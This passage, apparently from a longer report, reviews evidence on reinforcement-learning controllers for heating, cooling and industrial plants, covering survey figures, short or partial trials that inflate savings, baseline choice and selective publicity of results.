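The latest version of the hotel controller trains every night on the building's records. Software scores each new version on Sunday data kept out of training, then swaps it in and keeps the old file so that engineers can go back to it. Training also penalises commands that differ from those of the original controller, and one of the team's criteria for the first four weeks is that the typical difference should be no more than 5 percentage points. The penalty makes a sudden bad strategy unlikely, but it also makes a valuable new one unlikely, at least until the team loosens it.

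At Yokkaichi, engineers release new versions only occasionally, so each can have its own review. When staff spoke to Yokogawa, they were working on a new model and were relaxed about the risk because they could go straight back to the current one if it did not work. By then their fallback was another learned controller with a long operating record, and manual control was still available if that failed too.

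## What surveys and critics say about the published record

Few teams have described their plants in as much detail as those at the Trane sites, Yokkaichi and Darmstadt, and controllers that nobody writes about are missing from the published record. Surveys of the research give some idea of how typical these cases are.

### How many controllers reach real equipment

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, searched for research on heating and cooling buildings with RL or model predictive control. Of the 2,892 papers they found, 4 per cent were about field demonstrations. Only 14 of the 104 field papers they reviewed used RL, 11 in commercial buildings and three in homes.

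Al Sayed, Boodi and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings* that a much higher share of RL studies, 23 per cent, reached real buildings. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is a share of everything that a wide keyword search returned, including work on MPC, while the higher one is a share of the RL studies from 2019 onwards that the review selected.

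The September 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It sorted 63 papers, of which 28 proposed a way of controlling a facility. Eighteen of these relied on simulation or replayed data alone, and five had results from real infrastructure. The numbers are rough because one person sorted the papers and read only their abstracts. Reclassifying two of the simulation-only papers would lower their share from 64 per cent to below 60.

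The number of learned controllers may be even lower than five, because the survey's examples of production evidence include Gao's early neural network, which only predicted PUE, and a system that delays computing jobs until the electricity is cleaner.

Reported deployments are even rarer outside buildings and data centres. Lademann and colleagues know of very few RL deployments in industrial energy systems, and the one they highlight ran in the same Darmstadt factory as their own. In power systems, Su and colleagues found that RL is rarely used on real equipment, and mostly for low-risk tasks such as managing a building's energy.

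The surveys also include very few of the best-known cases. Khabbazi and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed papers about buildings, which excludes Google's announcements, Phaidra's account of Merck and the butadiene column at Yokkaichi. So a plant owner can't use an average from the surveys to judge whether the Yokkaichi result was typical.

### How long the trials ran and what they measured

Khabbazi and colleagues could determine the length of 198 field tests of RL or MPC, of which 82 lasted less than a week and 59 a month or more. The three RL tests in homes ran for three, five and five days. *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025) reviewed 73 deployments and found that MPC has run for whole seasons, while most RL trials lasted days or weeks and covered one or two zones of a building, partly because of safety concerns. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization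 of real buildings* (Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues, 2025) also found a lack of long-term studies.

By comparison, BCOOLER's three months and Yokkaichi's four years are unusually long records.

Most RL field papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' survey describe controllers designed to reduce energy use or energy cost. The controllers' rewards usually included penalties for breaching comfort and equipment limits, and several also favored smooth commands. BCOOLER is unusual in having no penalty weights.

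None of the 28 data centre studies accounted for water in its abstract, so their savings could include electricity saved by evaporating more water.

All 104 field papers reported benefits, but only 13 mentioned the costs or difficulties of deployment. One MPC project in a commercial building took 239 person-days, or about $143,000 at an assumed $600 a day. A site that spends $100,000 a year on energy and saves 13 per cent would need 11 years to recover that cost, so the controller could be a poor investment even though it saves energy.

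### How a trial can exaggerate a saving

Khabbazi and colleagues concluded that 71 per cent of the field papers used methods that may give unreliable savings. They looked for three problems.

In about a quarter of the tests, the team ran the new controller on the real building and compared it with a computer model of the old one. The error in such models is often as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control typically saves. Whoever tunes the model may also unconsciously choose a version that makes the old controller look wasteful. Reported savings were higher in these tests, though there were too few of them for a statistical test.

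Another is controlling only part of a building. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27 per cent when the controller ran some of the rooms and 13 per cent when it ran the whole building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derive the size of the error. Suppose a controller lets one zone get cooler in winter. Heat then flows in from the zone next door, whose heating has to work harder. If both zones pay the same, slowly changing price for heat, then

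$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat that flows between the zones per degree of difference, and $\alpha_{10}$ is the heat that flows from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In their simulated example, the controlled zone saved $1.83 over five days, but heating the neighbouring zone cost $1.21 more, so the building saved only $0.62. If the controlled room has no outside wall, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the whole saving is fictitious. Of 80 field papers on commercial buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this effect. Something similar can happen in any plant where the controlled part shares a load with the rest, as Merck's four chiller plants did.

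The last problem is that short tests can exaggerate savings. In homes, the average reported cost saving was 57 per cent in tests shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that a new controller starts with a warm building and leaves it cooler. For example, suppose a building needs 1,000 kWh of heating a day, and a new controller really saves 5 per cent but also lets the walls cool, which releases 500 kWh once. A three-day test would show a saving of 650 kWh out of 3,000, or 22 per cent. A 30-day test would show 7 per cent.

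The 53 tests left after removing the doubtful ones had average energy savings of 15 per cent in commercial buildings and 22 per cent in homes, with longer tests given more weight. All three RL tests in homes were too short to be included, so the figure for homes comes entirely from MPC. The commercial figure combines RL and MPC, and there is no reliable average for RL alone.

### Savings against what?

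None of these checks covers how well the old controller worked. A careful month-long trial on a whole building would pass all three even if nobody had adjusted the old controller's rules for ten years. The data centre survey found that papers often fail to specify their baseline, and it cites a review in which reported savings from machine learning ranged from 2 to 89 per cent.

Suppose that an RL controller runs an invented plant at an average of 230 kW. Its saving depends on which alternative the researchers choose:

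| Baseline | Power (kW) | Saving | What the saving includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | 300 | 23% | The benefit of any automation |
| Untuned rules | 270 | 15% | The benefit of tuning the rules |
| Tuned rules | 250 | 8% | The benefit of planning ahead |
| MPC | 235 | 2% | Only what RL adds to MPC |

All four figures are valid, but they answer different questions. An owner whose staff run the plant by hand will save 23 per cent by installing the controller, though tuned rules would provide more than two thirds of that saving. Among the documented cases, Yokkaichi's figure belongs in the top row and BCOOLER's in the third, while the Darmstadt controller did worse on cost than the rules it was compared with.

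Direct comparisons of RL with MPC on real equipment are rare. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* reports one, the trial in an Indiana house. RL cut energy use by about 21 per cent and took a third less effort to deploy than MPC, but MPC's savings were larger once the researchers adjusted for comfort.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of baseline. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google controller for the fans and water valves on a server floor. The controller learned a simple model of the floor from three hours of cautious random adjustments and used it to plan ahead. The team compared one day under this controller with a week under PID control, using only the periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

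The new controller cost 18 per cent less than PID by the formula it was minimising, but 6 per cent less in dollars. The formula squares fan speeds and valve openings, so it only approximates the bill. A second version, which controlled the cold aisle temperature directly, cost 9 per cent less than PID. PID was cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool, so the same trial could have favoured it in a week with those conditions.

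### A criticism of Google that its supposed authors did not make

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, write that Lazic and colleagues criticised Google's 2016 figure of 40 per cent for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues contains no such criticism and doesn't mention the figure. They write that DeepMind "demonstrated that it is possible to improve DC power usage efficiency (PUE)", citing an earlier paper by Gao. They describe their own work as complementary, because DeepMind's system adjusted water temperatures elsewhere in the plant.

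The closest thing to a complaint is in the peer reviews that NeurIPS 2018 published alongside the paper, where one reviewer wanted an experimental comparison with DeepMind's system, or at least an explanation of why this was impossible.

Jadhav and Liu also describe the 2018 result as a 17.9 per cent cost reduction. That figure matches the saving calculated with the controller's own formula, which is three times the saving in dollars.

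The critics' objection to the 2016 figure is reasonable, although they attribute the figure to the wrong people. DeepMind published it in a company announcement, and outsiders could not repeat the test.

### Company announcements as evidence

Announcements are often the only public source on a plant. When two large companies jointly name a site, the controller almost certainly exists and runs there, but announcements are much weaker evidence of how well it works.

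In October 2025, Gas Processing News published the announcement about Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. According to the announcement, Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator, checked them, and introduced them in three phases within the plant's existing control and safety system. The initial results included 10 to 15 per cent savings in amine and steam, about 5 per cent less power use, a more stable process and much less manual intervention. Yokogawa's president said the results had "exceeded expectations", though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

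The announcement omits the reward, the limits, the baseline, the length of the comparison, any failures, and how clean the treated gas was before and after, which makes the savings hard to interpret. A controller could cut amine and steam by the same percentages either by coordinating the equipment better or by letting the gas drift towards the edge of its quality limit. The amine and steam savings may also be largely the same saving, since plants of this kind use steam to strip the absorbed gases out of the amine, and less amine in circulation needs less steam.

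The data centre survey proposes nine items that every study should report. The Fadhili announcement gives three: where the test took place, which part of the plant it covered and the direct saving. It lacks the baseline and any record of broken limits. The survey's list does not include the reward, so a paper could report all nine items without saying what the controller was trying to achieve.

RLCore, a company that sells RL software, launched a product for water treatment plants in June 2026. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* claims that the software helps utilities use 15 to 25 per cent less chemicals and energy. The claim comes with no plant, baseline or period, and it gives one range for two different savings. As at Fadhili, the figure means little without data on the quality of the product. A treatment plant can save chemicals by dosing more precisely, or by leaving a smaller margin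 between its water and the legal limit. The software also keeps learning during operation, so a result from one month may not describe the strategy it uses the next.

Peer review does not guarantee full reporting. Khabbazi and colleagues had to ask researchers for missing information on 45 of the 104 papers they reviewed, and most of them replied.

### Why harmful surprises may go unreported

A supplier has little reason to publish a failure, and its customer may not want competitors or regulators to read about one. Many failures are also easy to overlook. If a controller behaves badly in shadow mode or while people are vetting its recommendations, it never takes over, so there is no deployment to announce. If it behaves badly later, the plant returns to its conventional rules and keeps running, so a fallback that works well leaves little to report. Wear may appear years later, when nobody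 can tell whether the controller caused it.

Selective publicity can greatly distort the public record. Suppose 100 plants try a learned controller, which works at 60 of them and disappoints at 40. If companies publicise 30 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the disappointments, readers will hear of 18 successes and probably at most one disappointment. They would conclude that these controllers nearly always work.

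Research papers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Khabbazi and colleagues note that impressive results are easier to publish. *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* generally included only papers with at least ten citations, which may exclude trials that attracted little interest. Journals do still publish unfavourable results. Khabbazi and colleagues list an MPC trial across nine houses in which the change in energy use ranged from a 91 per cent saving to a 30 per cent increase. The fullest account of an RL controller performing worse than rule-based control comes from a university team working in its own research factory, probably in part because the team had no product to sell.

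The published accounts of the Google, Trane, Yokkaichi, Merck and Darmstadt controllers describe no case in which an owner permanently withdrew a controller because of its behaviour. Given who wrote most of them, this is weak evidence that it has never happened. In milder cases, Yokogawa modified the Yokkaichi controller after studying how it behaved, Phaidra and Merck added a fifth controller when the first four did worse than expected, and BCOOLER sometimes broke its limits badly enough for rule-based control to take over.

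*Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* recommends that future trials run for several seasons, with controlled updates and monitored procedures for returning to an earlier version. If plants also published a log of every return to the old controller and the reason for it, readers could count how often the new controller caused unexpected problems.
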